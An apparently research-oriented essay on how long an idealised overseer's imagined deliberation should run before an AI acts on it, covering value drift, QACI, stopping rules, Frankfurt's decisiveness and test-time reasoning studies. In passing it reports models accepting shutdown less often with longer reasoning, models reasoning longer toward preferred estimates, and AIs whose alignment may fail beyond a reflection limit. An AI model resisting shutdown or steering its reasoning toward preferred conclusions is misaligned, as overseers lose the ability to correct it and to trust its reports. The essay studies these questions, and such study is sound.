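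Much of this evidence compares people of different ages at one time, so it cannot separate the effects of age from those of upbringing. A woman of seventy may value tradition because she has grown older or because she grew up when most people valued it. Researchers can separate the two better by following the same people for years, but few have done so for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* uses 11 years of data. Most of the earlier studies of this kind that it describes lasted between three months and three years, though the longest dataset, from Germany, covered 26 years. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* follows Germans from their late twenties into their forties. According to its introduction, researchers broadly assume that values stay rather stable after youth, but the earlier evidence for this is scarce and largely inconclusive.

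Schwartz lists three possible causes of change in adults: war and other events that affect a whole society, physical decline with age, and events in a person's own life, such as marriage or the birth of a child. An imagined physician alone with her books would experience none of these. She might change less than real people do, or more because nothing tied her to ordinary life.

People also seem to be poor judges of how much they will change. For a 2013 paper, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change relatively little in the next ten, a pattern the psychologists called the end of history illusion. If this is right, the physician may approve of fifty years' reflection today partly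 because she cannot imagine how different she would become.

Later researchers have suggested other explanations. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, people aged 18 to 40 said they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but did not expect to become more open. An earlier analysis of many studies found a similar pattern in actual personality change, with openness rising until adolescence and then staying level until old age. The match is better for an 18-year-old looking back at childhood than for a 40-year-old looking back at 30. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* considers the possibility that British people like to think they have improved greatly and are now at their best, which leaves little room for further change.

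The wording of the questions may matter too. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* points out that Quoidbach and his colleagues asked about fixed dates, which can remind people of what was happening to them then, such as exams, so three of its four studies ask about the past and future in general. None of these criticisms shows that people foresee change accurately, and *Personality traits are less stable than people think* concludes what its title says. But its data come only from Western democracies, and it looks at changes in the average. If half of a group became more loyal to their families and the other half less, the average might not change.

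Ten thousand years is about 385 times as long as the longest of these studies. This matters because patterns that look alike over two decades can become very different later. Suppose researchers survey how much people care about family, then repeat the survey years later. A correlation of 1 means the early answers predict the later ones perfectly, and 0 means they don't predict them at all. The table compares two invented patterns that both give 0.8 after ten years. In the first, values keep changing at the same rate forever. In the second, half of the differences between people come from a core that never changes.

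| Time between surveys | Steady change | Permanent core |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 18 years | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 26 years | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 50 years | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00 | 0.50 |

After 18 years, the two patterns differ by only 0.03, which a survey could easily miss. After ten thousand years, one leaves no trace of the original differences and the other preserves half of them. Data from ordinary lives can help the physician judge how she might change over ten or twenty years of reflection, but they are little help with fifty years in an imagined study and almost no help with millennia.

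These surveys also measure change, but not whether it is drift. If someone cares less about her family at 45 than she did at 25, researchers would need to know whether her younger self would have accepted the change as a correction. They could ask 25-year-olds which changes they would regard as improvements, then return twenty years later to see which had happened.

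## Budgets fixed in advance

The physician can set a fixed budget before the imagined deliberation begins, say a month for the choice between the drug trial and the blood test. The AI then acts on whatever she would answer when the month ends. This lets her rule out fifty years of reflection without knowing how they would change her. She sets the limit while she still has the values the AI is meant to serve, so no later self can extend it. The AI is also sure to get an answer.

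A fixed budget also keeps her from prolonging her deliberation until she reaches a conclusion she likes. AI models show a similar tendency. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes tests in which models estimated quantities, and most of them reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the unwelcome side of a threshold.

The budget doesn't determine what counts as her answer if she is still working when time runs out. Suppose that after a month she has found the failed trial and favours the blood test, but is waiting for a paper that gives the dose. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that this paper will bring her back to the drug trial. The AI would fund the blood test if it took her current favourite, but the drug trial if it took her best guess about where she would end up. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) draws this distinction for AI reasoning, separating the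 probability that a model's answer is correct if someone stops it now from the probability that its final answer will be correct if it continues. These probabilities can differ until the reasoning ends.

Knowing the deadline may also distort the overseer's thinking. In the last week she may avoid reopening a question because she would have no time to settle it again. If the AI hides the deadline, time may run out just after she has abandoned one view and before she has examined the next. She could reduce both problems by keeping a usable answer from the first day and revising it as she goes, so that she would lose only the latest revision if interrupted.

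### One day, repeated

Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* describes QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), a proposal that uses a fixed interval as its unit of reflection. Before the AI starts, a computer gives the user a very large file of random data, called the question. The user thinks for a set time, one day in an early version, and saves an answer. The AI's goal then depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained something else, such as a request for an action that saves the world.

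The random data identify the person and the day, since nothing else is likely to match such a long file. The interval is in the AI's past, so the AI cannot manipulate the real user into giving a convenient answer. One of Leake's characters objects that this locks in the user's values. The others reply that a reasonable user would ask for people to be able to reflect and change their minds, and want to lock in only the basic standards for doing so.

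One day is very little time for such a request, so the user can return notes instead of a final answer. The AI then works out what the user would do on the same day with those notes in the file. This repeats until the user's answer begins with a phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure:", followed by mathematics that scores the AI's possible actions. Leake regards the result as a version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition that lets the user run a long reflection.

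If the physician were the user, ten years of thought would take about 3,650 imagined days. Each day would begin with the same woman on the same morning, and she would know about the earlier days only from the notes in the file. Her window and her unbroken stretch would each last one day, and the total labour would be ten years. Unlike the daily delegates that Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed, her copies would not keep their memories, so only the notes could drift for longer than a day.

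They would also have the same trouble as the programmers who took ten-minute turns, because each has to read before she can add anything. In one version, the file holds a gigabyte, which as plain text would take her about 11,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading time would therefore limit her long before the size of the file did. She could save some of that time by writing software that helps later copies find what they need.

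QACI therefore fixes the length of each interval but lets the user decide when the series ends. A designer who wanted a fixed total could stop after the 3,650th day, but the file might then contain only notes. In Leake and Persson's formal version, *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, the returned text must make sense as mathematics, and a text such as "hello" yields nothing. Stopping the series early could leave the AI without a goal, unless every copy began her notes with a provisional scoring of actions.

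The formal version does not enforce the one-day limit, so the length of the interval depends on the imagined physician keeping to her instructions. That version defines the answer as a file that lies in the future of the altered question and carries a signature computed from the question and the answer. If several files match, the definition favours the one closest in time, which makes it harder for an attacker to plant a false answer. If the physician worked for two days and then saved her file, that file would count.

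Long series also give accidents more chances to happen. One critic imagined a truck killing the user during a walk, millions of repetitions in, or a coffee cup falling on the keyboard and entering rubbish that the AI then treats as mathematics. If one day in a million went wrong, the chance of failure would be about 0.4 per cent over 3,650 days and 63 per cent over a million days. A defender suggested putting slightly different versions of the question to 1,000 copies at each step and ignoring garbled answers. He had no remedy for a strange idea that spread among the copies, though he thought this unlikely.

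### A toy model of the best length

Choosing a budget means weighing the errors that more thought would correct against the drift it would allow. A toy model, not taken from any of these proposals, illustrates how the two might balance.

Suppose the physician's view of how much an old patient's extra year should count is a single number. The right number is the one she would accept, at the start, as a correction. Her first opinion is wrong by B, and reflection shrinks this error at rate k, so that Be^(−kt) remains after t years. Early thought therefore helps more than later thought. AI models show diminishing returns too: *s1* (2025) reports that the benefits of a larger thinking budget eventually flatten out. Meanwhile, drift pushes her view up or down at random and adds variance σ² each year. Her expected squared error is

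M(t) = B²e^(−2kt) + σ²t.

More reflection helps as long as the first term falls faster than the second rises. The best time to stop is when the two rates are equal:

2kB²e^(−2kt) = σ², which gives t = ln(2kB²/σ²)/(2k).

With B = 1, k = 1 and σ² = 0.02, the best length is ln(100)/2, or 2.3 years. With a tenth of the drift, it is ln(1,000)/2, or 3.45 years. The increase is only about 14 months because little of the original error is left to correct after two or three years.

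The result changes if something pulls her back. Suppose regular contact with her family and colleagues returns her drifted view towards its starting point at the same rate k, without undoing her real corrections. The variance from drift then levels off at σ²/(2k), and the expected squared error becomes

M(t) = σ²/(2k) + (B² − σ²/(2k))e^(−2kt).

With these numbers, the error falls throughout and approaches 0.01, so she needs no cutoff. The same holds whenever B² is larger than σ²/(2k).

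| Length of reflection | Error with σ² = 0.02 | Error with σ² = 0.002 | Error with σ² = 0.02 and a pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 year | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.144 |
| 2.3 years | 0.056 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 3.45 years | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| 10 years | 0.200 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 50 years | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.010 |

In the first case, she is as wrong after fifty years of reflection as she was at the start. Near the best length, however, stopping too early leads to a larger error than stopping too late. Her error is 0.155 if she stops 1.3 years too early, but only about 0.07 if she stops 1.3 years too late.

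The argument for a cutoff therefore depends on whether drift accumulates, and the surveys of people's values could not distinguish steady change from change around a permanent core. Nobody has measured k or σ² for anyone's moral views. Assuming a pull is also generous, because a family that talks the physician out of strange conclusions may also talk her out of true ones.

### Different budgets for different questions

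The formula gives each question its own budget. If the physician is already nearly right about her duty to her father, so that B is 0.1, the best length is ln(1)/2, which is zero, and any reflection would do more harm than good. If she learns slowly about some other question, so that k is 0.1 and B is 1, the best length is 11.5 years, and she still ends with an error of 0.33. The question about the dose in the earlier trial involves almost no values that could drift, so she could study it for as long as it took.

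This supports giving more time to questions the overseer is unsure about, as Gloor's reply to Carlsmith suggested, but it has the same weakness. The overseer has to estimate B before she reflects, and the eighteenth-century man would have estimated his own B as close to zero.

She could instead set budgets by subject. A participant in Armstrong's discussion worried more about a self who had lived for ten thousand years than about one who had spent them on a single problem, but made an exception for metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, where some change in values might be welcome. However, a person does not always stay on the subject, and a physician given ten years to study doses might spend five of them wondering whether medicine is worth doing.

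Designers could limit how much an AI reflects on its values, instead of how long it deliberates. One idea from 2024 is that an AI could stay aligned up to a certain amount of this reflection but become misaligned beyond it. Such an AI would be safe as long as it stayed under that limit.

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) explain why such a limit might not hold. Long tasks require "stepping back", which means dropping an approach that isn't working and returning to the goal behind it. The most efficient rule is to step back whenever a fresh look would change what one does next. But if a fresh look would lead the AI to change its highest goals, then following this rule means reconsidering those too. Training that makes an AI better at long projects might therefore also lead it to exceed the limit.

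The researchers tested parts of this argument on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. In one experiment, the models had to try factoring quadratic equations first and switch to the general formula if that failed. The researchers compared when a model switched with when it said, if interrupted, that it should switch. Another experiment tested whether the models' preferences were stable. GPT-4, the more capable model, followed the stepping-back rule more closely but had less stable preferences. Two models, both now far out of date, are thin evidence for a trend. The paper's sample transcript also shows an equation that factors easily, although the equations were supposed to be impossible to factor.

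People are a partial counterexample, because they finish long projects while rarely asking whether their deepest goals are right. A mind at roughly human level may therefore be able to work for years under such a limit.

### A week compared with ten thousand years

The same participant suggests that the overseer compare copies that reflect for anything from one week to ten thousand years, in which case she might not have to choose a single length. If every copy gave the same answer, the length would not matter for that question.

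Disagreement between copies would also be informative, because in the toy model their spread shows how much random drift there is. With σ² = 0.02 and no pull, their answers would have a standard deviation of 0.14 after one year, 0.28 after four and 0.57 after sixteen. After ten thousand years it would be 14, and agreement would be surprising. With the pull, the standard deviation would stay close to 0.1 from the first year on. The physician could use how the spread changed over time to decide whether she needed a cutoff and roughly where to put it.

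Averaging would also allow longer budgets. If 100 copies drift independently, the average of their answers has a hundredth of the variance, and the best length in the toy model rises from 2.3 to 4.6 years. Averaging doesn't reduce drift that all the copies share, but comparing copies that deliberated for different lengths of time can sometimes reveal it. If all the one-year copies favour the physician's father and all the fifty-year copies favour the strangers, something changed in between, though she can't tell from the comparison whether the change was a correction.

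The prediction is again the weak point. If the AI cannot work out how ten thousand years of reflection would go, it may simply extend its one-year answer. The answers for different durations would then agree because the AI had made the same guess for all of them. Agreement is more trustworthy when the durations are short enough to test on the real physician.

Some AI models already express inconsistent value preferences when the length of their answers varies. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the value preferences in models' short answers with those in their long arguments. In pretrained models without further alignment training, the two were very weakly correlated.

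### AI models that reason for longer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can vary its length. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes the answers worse. They measured length in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. In one set of tests, they told the models how much to reason, with budgets from zero to about 16,000 tokens in some cases. In the other, they let the models decide how much to reason and ranked five answers to each question by length.

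On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, accuracy fell more consistently with length when the models chose how long to reason than when a budget was imposed, where the results were mixed. This comparison is close to the choice between a fixed budget and deliberation that the thinker ends. The longest answers often contained much second-guessing and tests of every possible arrangement.

A model may reason for longer because it is already going wrong, so a link between length and error does not show that fixed budgets are better. *Value Leakage* reports that longer reasoning went with less biased estimates in most of its models, but warns that this does not show the extra reasoning removed the bias, since the models' first estimates affected how long they went on. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits errors into a consistent part and a random part, much as the toy model does. The random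 share grew as models reasoned for longer, even on tasks of similar difficulty, but it shrank when the researchers gave the models larger reasoning budgets or combined several answers.

A result from one of Gema and colleagues' tasks also resembles the pull in the toy model. Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from their habits. Without extended reasoning, it relied sensibly on hours of study. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, which predict grades less well. Giving it a few examples of real students and their grades largely corrected the shift.

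The results on values are less clear. Gema and colleagues asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As reasoning grew longer, the rate of accepting answers fell from 60 to 47 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3, and stayed at about 71 or 72 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The researchers focused on this test because its trends were clear, while most of their other safety tests gave flat or noisy results.

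In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five newer models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off, or at its lowest setting, and then on. The models changed their yes-or-no verdicts in 1 to 9 per cent of scenarios and the ethical theory they named in 9 to 19 per cent. Some of these changes may be noise, because verdicts also varied when a model answered the same scenario again in the same mode. On the 21 scenarios that divided the models, the average number of model pairs that agreed rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten, but the increase was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for one model to 2,639 for another.

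The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter as well as its length. In *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), two models sometimes acted against their own moral judgment. Reasoning about what was at stake brought their choices closer to that judgment than a non-moral task of the same length did. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used Schwartz's ten values and found that step-by-step reasoning moved models towards self-enhancement and conservation.

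Reasoning can also hide a change in values without removing it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) set fixed reasoning limits for a small model. In a condition labelled 75 per cent harmful, the measured shift in self-interest was about 21 percentage points with no reasoning and 5 with a limit of 256 tokens, although that limit cut the reasoning off in most runs. The measured shift shrank partly because reasoning pushed all the models towards the top of the scale, which left little room for differences. At 4,096 tokens, runs that hit the limit appeared to have drifted somewhat more than runs that finished. That difference was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the interrupted runs were also the longest, so it doesn't establish that interruptions do harm.

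None of these experiments measures how a human overseer would change. A few thousand tokens are a few pages of text, and the model starts afresh on the next question, whereas the physician would carry each year's conclusions into the next. Training also shapes how a model talks about itself, so a different answer about being switched off may reflect a change in style rather than in what the model would do. Like the surveys of people's values, the experiments measure change but not whether that change is drift.

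They bear more directly on the AI that has to predict what she would conclude. That AI has its own reasoning budget, separate from hers. It might use 16,000 tokens to predict what she would think after ten minutes, or 200 to predict what she would think after ten years. If longer reasoning leads it to weigh the wrong evidence, or its own values bias its estimates, its prediction can be wrong even when the physician's budget is well chosen.

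## Deliberation the overseer ends

An overseer can let the person inside the imagined deliberation think until she declares herself finished, rather than fixing a budget in advance. QACI does this in part, by letting the user end the series of days.

Gloor (2022), in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, describes a version with no set length, in which the person deliberating decides when to stop. He calls it his favorite thinking environment. The person lives somewhere comfortable with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows every school of philosophy and tries not to favor any values. She chooses which questions to ask and which experiments to run. She can talk to simulated historical figures, study where other people's reflection led them, and experiment on copies of herself, for instance to see what she would believe if she had read the same philosophers in a different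 order. The copies write reports for her, and she may put one in charge if she trusts its judgment more than her own. Whoever is in charge at the end gives the AI a precise statement of her values.

For contrast, Gloor mentions a much stricter environment in which an AI prepares a tree of yes-or-no questions and the person's answers sort her into a type, as in a personality quiz. The process would always end, and designers could prevent it from producing fanatical values. Gloor would not want to go through it himself, because it gives a person too little understanding of the result to control it.

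The best argument for letting the overseer decide when to stop is that nobody can know beforehand how long a question needs. Suppose the physician will need either one month or three years, equally likely, to work out how much an old patient's extra year should count, and she can't tell which until she has started. With a budget of one month, she fails to finish half the time. With a budget of three years, she always finishes, but half the time she keeps thinking for 35 months after she has her answer, when she has little left to correct and could drift. If she stops when she is done, she always finishes and takes 18.5 months on average. Similarly, the best length in the toy model depended on how wrong she was at the start and how quickly she learned, and she can discover both only by reflecting.

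All this assumes that she can tell when she is done and that the person who stops still speaks for the person who started.

### When she never finishes

Gloor places people on a spectrum between conservative reflection, where they guard the convictions they already have, and open-minded reflection, where they try to learn as much as possible before forming any. Since the reflection has to produce a result, even an open-minded person must eventually start to commit herself.

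If moral realism is true, meaning that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, she can commit herself once she sees which claims those are. Gloor thinks moral realism is probably false, and that there are several equally defensible ways to spell out what "doing good" means. In that case, she may learn everything relevant and still find that no answer stands out. Her choices may always feel a bit arbitrary, however good her adviser is. Gloor thinks people partly discover their values and partly create them, and that they tend to overlook the second part. If so, someone who only waits to discover her values may never finish deliberating.

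*Systematically inchoate questions* (Shawn, 2018) quotes a similar claim from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt thought that asking how people should live leads to "an endless circle", because nobody can work out what they have good reason to care about without starting from something they already care about.

The number of questions the physician has to settle can depend heavily on her habits. As a simple model, suppose each question she settles raises r new ones on average. If r is 0.5, one initial question leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 questions in total. If r is 0.9 the total is 10, and if r is 0.99 it is 100. If r is 1 or more, the average total is infinite. A conviction lowers r because it closes some questions without a full investigation. A physician who is sure that daughters owe their fathers something doesn't have to study every theory on which they owe nothing,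 while an open-minded one may raise new questions faster than she can settle them.

One commenter on Gloor's post doubted that anyone could safely form convictions early. The commenter was too confused about consciousness and other topics, and hoped that future technology would help people understand the arguments better. The commenter added that a persuasive argument could always change a decision made today unless the person blocked such arguments, which seemed dangerous. Gloor replied that having a conviction means little more than being very confident that one won't change one's mind and being concerned about changing it for reasons one would not endorse. He too would leave consciousness open, but he saw no need for a superintelligent adviser before deciding how far to live for others, because people have to act on that question now and can already examine most of the relevant considerations.

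If both are right about themselves, one would reach an answer in an environment where the other might not. An AI that waits for the physician's declaration needs to know which kind of person she is. It also has to predict what she would conclude, and Gloor warns that small differences in the set-up could lead the same person to different conclusions, each held confidently. In that case, nothing about her determines which conclusion the AI should act on.

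### When she stops too soon

Years in an artificial environment may be lonely, boring or too strange. Gloor mentions that someone might have a breakdown, or impulsively lock in a set of values "to be done with it". Adding other people would help with the loneliness, but the physician might then adopt their values out of sympathy or to impress them.

She may also have less reason to take care. The outside world is on pause, so nobody is dying while she thinks, and Gloor expects the reflection to feel more like writing a long-planned novel than like an urgent mission. That could make her patient, or it could make the exercise seem pointless after the tenth month. The people who cut short their "slow" judgments in the study by Evans and colleagues are a small real example.

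A short deliberation can be adequate. If the physician has known for years what she owes her father, she might reasonably finish in an afternoon. Someone who is fed up may finish just as quickly and use the same words. To distinguish the two cases, the AI would have to predict why she stopped, and the stopping rule would have to specify which reasons for stopping are acceptable.

### When a changed person stops

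The environment could also change her. In Gloor's example, someone asks for an experiment about different kinds of pleasure and then spends centuries in pleasure simulations, until she has forgotten most of her ideals. In another, a piece of candy is so delicious that people will give up everything else they value for more of it. Being changed in this way may feel like being convinced by an argument. Attackers could simulate her environment to learn how to influence her, and even a well-meaning adviser could push her towards values that it mistakenly believed were hers.

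A physician who has changed in unwanted ways can still deliberate for decades, examine every objection and calmly declare herself finished. This failure is harder to notice than a deliberation that never ends, which produces no answer, or one that lasts two months, which may look hasty. Gloor considers the risk of such changes a good reason to form some convictions early. If the physician distrusts her ability to avoid unwanted changes, and some of her views are too important to risk, she can keep those views out of the reflection.

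### A rule that depends only on the final state

In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong traces this failure to the stopping rule. He calls a stopping condition local if it depends only on the situation when the process stops and not on where the process began or how it got there. "Stop when she no longer wants to change her mind" and "stop when she declares herself finished" are both local.

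Two of Armstrong's examples are imagined futures. In one, people pursue pleasure until they resemble the lotus-eaters of Greek myth, and none wants to wake up. In the other, people whose minds run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to stay competitive, until they destroy their own identities. Both futures are stable because nobody is left who would object. Armstrong also counts Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as local, since it ends where the idealised self sees no further need to change.

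Armstrong illustrates the danger with a game. Two players each start with the number 1,000,000 and take turns changing their own number to anything from 0 to 1,000,000, until neither wants to change it again. They think only one move ahead. The player with the strictly lower number earns a bonus of two euros. As Armstrong words it, each player also seems to receive the number they named. In that case, the second player would only break even by undercutting the first, and the numbers would hardly fall. They would fall a long way, as he describes, if both players received the lower number and whoever named it also got the bonus. The game would then be a variant of the traveller's dilemma, a well-known puzzle in game theory.

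| Move | A's number | B's number | A receives | B receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| 1 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 | €1,000,001 | €999,999 | €2,000,000 |
| 2 | 999,999 | 999,998 | €999,998 | €1,000,000 | €1,999,998 |
| 3 | 999,997 | 999,998 | €999,999 | €999,997 | €1,999,996 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| 999,999 | 1 | 2 | €3 | €1 | €4 |
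| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 | €0 | €2 | €2 |

Each move earns one euro for the player who makes it, but after a million moves the players have gone from two million euros to two. They stop there because the stopping condition, that neither player can gain by moving again, holds only at the bottom. Two players who started at 500 would end in the same place, since the starting point affects only how long the descent takes.

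The game shows that a local condition permits a reflecting person to travel far, but not that she would. The players fall only because each step benefits them, so something similar would have to push the physician in one direction. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* suggests one such push, which is that a system that loses something of value tends not to get it back. Someone exploring a possible future might become so enamoured of it that she overwrites her own objections, and she would then have no reason to restore them.

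### Armstrong's three remedies

Armstrong's main remedy is to penalise the process for moving too far from the person's initial values. Nobody can state those values exactly, but he thinks we can still tell that some values are further from them than others. A world that exists only to make paperclips is very far from them, and one in which recognisable people do recognisable things is much closer. The distance measure he later suggested is one way to set the penalty.

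Suppose each player in the game also pays 60 cents for every euro between their number and 1,000,000. The first player still gains 40 cents by dropping to 999,999, but the second would lose 20 cents by undercutting to 999,998, so the game ends after one move. With a penalty of only 10 cents per euro, the numbers never fall by more than ten, because a player who has gone that far does better to jump back to 1,000,000. The other player then jumps to 999,999, the descent starts again, and the game never ends. A small penalty for moving away from the starting point can therefore limit drift and still leave the AI without an answer.

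A second remedy is to stop anyone inside the process, including the AI, from steering it. Armstrong calls this a partial measure, because it turns directed drift into random drift. If the physician's values moved one step a day in the same direction for ten years, they would end up 3,650 steps away. If each step went randomly forwards or backwards, they would typically end up about 60 steps away, and about 190 after a century. This is a great improvement, but the distance can still grow without limit.

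The third remedy is to restrict the methods the AI may use, for instance by forbidding coercion or allowing only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts that this would work, because anyone who could define coercion would already be close to solving the larger problem. The restrictions also come from experience with people, who currently can rarely change one another's deepest values by talking. Our rules have therefore never needed to distinguish a pleasant ten-minute conversation from brainwashing, and Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks what happens when the two are the same thing. Gloor's mansion depends heavily on this remedy, because its main safeguard is an adviser who tries to be neutral, and Gloor suspects that complete neutrality may be impossible.

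Armstrong's readers questioned both his account of the problem and his solution. One argued that people object to the lotus-eaters because they don't want to become like them, and that the stability of that future has little to do with it. A future that alternated between lotus-eating and mindless outsourcing, the reader said, would be about as bad. So a stable destination might be perfectly good, including the true morality that moral realists hope to reach. Armstrong answered that if a destination is good, we should be able to tell now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. If its supporters can't show this, they should let him tie the process to present values, since doing so would change little if they are right.

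The reader is right that these futures are bad for reasons other than their stability. But this does not fix the stopping rule, because a bad stable state would satisfy it as easily as a good one. Armstrong's answer works less well for people whose present values are badly wrong, such as the eighteenth-century man in Gloor's objection.

Another reader proposed that the AI ask its questions in every possible way and look for answers that agree. It could begin by asking people how they would like it to find out what they really want. This is harder to manipulate than a single conversation. Armstrong replied that people's values contradict one another, and that their views about how to resolve the contradictions conflict even more. Someone else thought that people could not have such discussions unless they agreed, at some level, on the rules. They may need to agree on the rules of argument,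 but Gloor and his commenter share those and still disagree about when a person should stop listening to new arguments and commit herself.

### Deciding whether to go on deciding

Even without outside influence or drift, the physician has to judge whether further thought is worthwhile. That judgment itself takes thought, so she also has to decide how long to spend on it, and then how long to spend on that decision. The philosopher Holly Smith and the economist Barton Lipman wrote about this regress in 1991.

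The regress need not take forever. If she thinks about her father for 30 days, spends a tenth of that time deciding whether to continue, a tenth of that deciding how long to spend on it, and so on, the total is 30/(1 − 0.1) = 33.3 days. But no real person goes through infinitely many levels. Wherever she stops, she has not examined her last decision to stop, and her stopping point may seem arbitrary.

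Frankfurt faced the same complaint about his account of what makes someone a person. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) traces the dispute. In 1971 Frankfurt argued that persons, unlike other animals, care about which of their desires move them to act. The physician may want to skip a visit to her father and also want not to act on that desire. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked what gives the second desire special authority, since she could have a third desire about it, and a fourth about the third. Frankfurt had said that a decisive commitment ends the series. Watson replied that simply refusing to form further desires of this kind is arbitrary.

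In *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988), Frankfurt defended the decisive stop by comparing it with arithmetic. Suppose the physician adds up the patients in a trial and gets 1,204, then adds them again and gets the same number. If she makes a mistake in one sum out of a hundred, and her mistakes are independent, the chance that both sums are wrong is one in 10,000, and the chance that both are wrong in the same way is smaller still. She could keep checking, but she stops decisively because her results agree and she expects any further check to confirm them.

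This reply works well where a question resembles a sum. It also shows that a justified declaration would have to express a belief that more thought would not change the answer. But Holton, in *Free Will XII*, notes that the comparison does not seem to suit inner conflict. The physician torn between her father and the strangers has no two results that agree. She has to embrace one desire over the other, and Frankfurt doesn't analyse what such a choice consists of. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* sets a stricter standard, requiring a non-arbitrary stopping point for self-evaluation to rest on something independent of the desires a person happens to have. Someone's strongest desire might be to howl at the moon every evening, but its strength would not justify it.

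A person can also remove a conflict by disowning one side of it. Peeters reports that the philosopher David Velleman likened Frankfurt's decisive choice to repression in Freud's patient known as the Rat Man. The patient both loved and hated his father, acknowledged only the love, and became ill because the hatred still affected him. If the physician ended her deliberation this way, she would declare the question closed while part of her still disagreed.

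In 1992 Frankfurt revised his account to emphasize satisfaction, which he defined as the "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter" one's state of mind. On this view, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nobody can avoid ambivalence by an act of will. The physician could therefore make the declaration an AI was waiting for while she was still divided. If the AI waited for satisfaction instead, it might wait forever. Satisfaction is also a local stopping condition in Armstrong's sense, and the lotus-eaters fully meet it.

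### When someone else has to live with the answer

Frankfurt was writing about people who decide for themselves. He says that someone who decisively adopts a desire makes it her own and to that extent makes herself who she is. This gives her a good claim to act on it in her own life. But the real physician has a father who needs care that month and savings to lose, while the imagined physician in the mansion has neither. A desire the imagined physician adopts does not thereby become the real physician's own.

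This hardly matters for questions like the sum. If the imagined physician stops because she has found the dose in the earlier trial and checked it against the published paper, the real physician has the same reasons to accept the result, as does anyone else who can read the paper. But the imagined physician's decision about her father may settle what she herself wants without giving the real physician any reason to agree.

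They also have different stakes. Another year of thought means a year of boredom and loneliness for the imagined physician, but no loss for the real one. The imagined physician also escapes the consequences of a mistake, so even if she still had the real physician's values, she could be tempted to stop as soon as her boredom outweighed her curiosity. If she enjoyed the mansion, she might instead be tempted to keep going long after her answer had settled. Frankfurt's reply shows that she could stop for a good reason, but a stopping rule that relies only on her declaration cannot ensure that she will.

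### Mixed rules

Designers can let the person stop when she chooses and still guard against some of these failures. Take the question of what share of her savings the physician should spend on her father's care. She starts at 100 per cent. Suppose the imagined reflection could go in four ways:

- She settles. She moves to 90 per cent after 18 months and to 80 after three years, because she sees that the last fifth would buy him nothing he wants. She declares herself finished after four years.
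- She wavers. She switches to 60 per cent after six months, to 90 a year later, back to 60 a year after that, and so on without ever finishing.
- She gives up. After two months she says 50 per cent, because she is lonely and wants to go home. If she had to continue, she would recover and reach 80 in the same way as the physician who settles.
- She drifts. Her answer falls by ten points at the end of each year, because her family means less to her the longer she goes without seeing them. She reaches zero after ten years and declares herself finished after eleven.

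The table compares her own declaration with three mixed rules. The first lets her stop early but caps deliberation at five years. The second ignores her declaration and stops once her answer has stayed the same for two years. The third lets her stop whenever she likes, but each extra year needs approval from the starting physician, a fresh copy of her as she was at the beginning, who reads an account of what has changed and why. If the copy refuses, the AI acts on the last answer the copy accepted.

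| Stopping rule | She settles | She wavers | She gives up | She drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own declaration | 80% after 4 years | No answer | 50% after 2 months | 0% after 11 years |
| Her declaration, or a 5-year cap | 80% after 4 years | 60% after 5 years | 50% after 2 months | 50% after 5 years |
| Two years without change | 80% after 5 years | No answer | 80% after 5 years | 0% after 12 years |
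| Her declaration, with yearly approval | 80% after 4 years | Depends on the starting physician | 50% after 2 months | 90%, if she refuses at the second review |

The cap prevents the deliberation from going on forever, but not from stopping early. It also limits the time available for drift, although half of the father's money is already gone when the cap applies. The wavering physician's 60 per cent would have been 90 if the cap had applied a year earlier, so the AI has an answer but little reason to trust it.

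Requiring two years without a change of answer protects against impulsive stops. It also applies Frankfurt's arithmetic, since a long quiet period is some evidence that more thought would not change the answer. But an answer can also stay the same because no correction has arrived yet. If corrections arrive at random, once every two years on average, the chance that any given two-year period contains none is 37 per cent. A four-year waiting period lowers the chance to 14 per cent but gives the deliberation two more years in which to drift. The physician could also satisfy the rule by refusing to think and repeating "50 per cent" until the time was up, and a person whose views had hardened would satisfy it easily.

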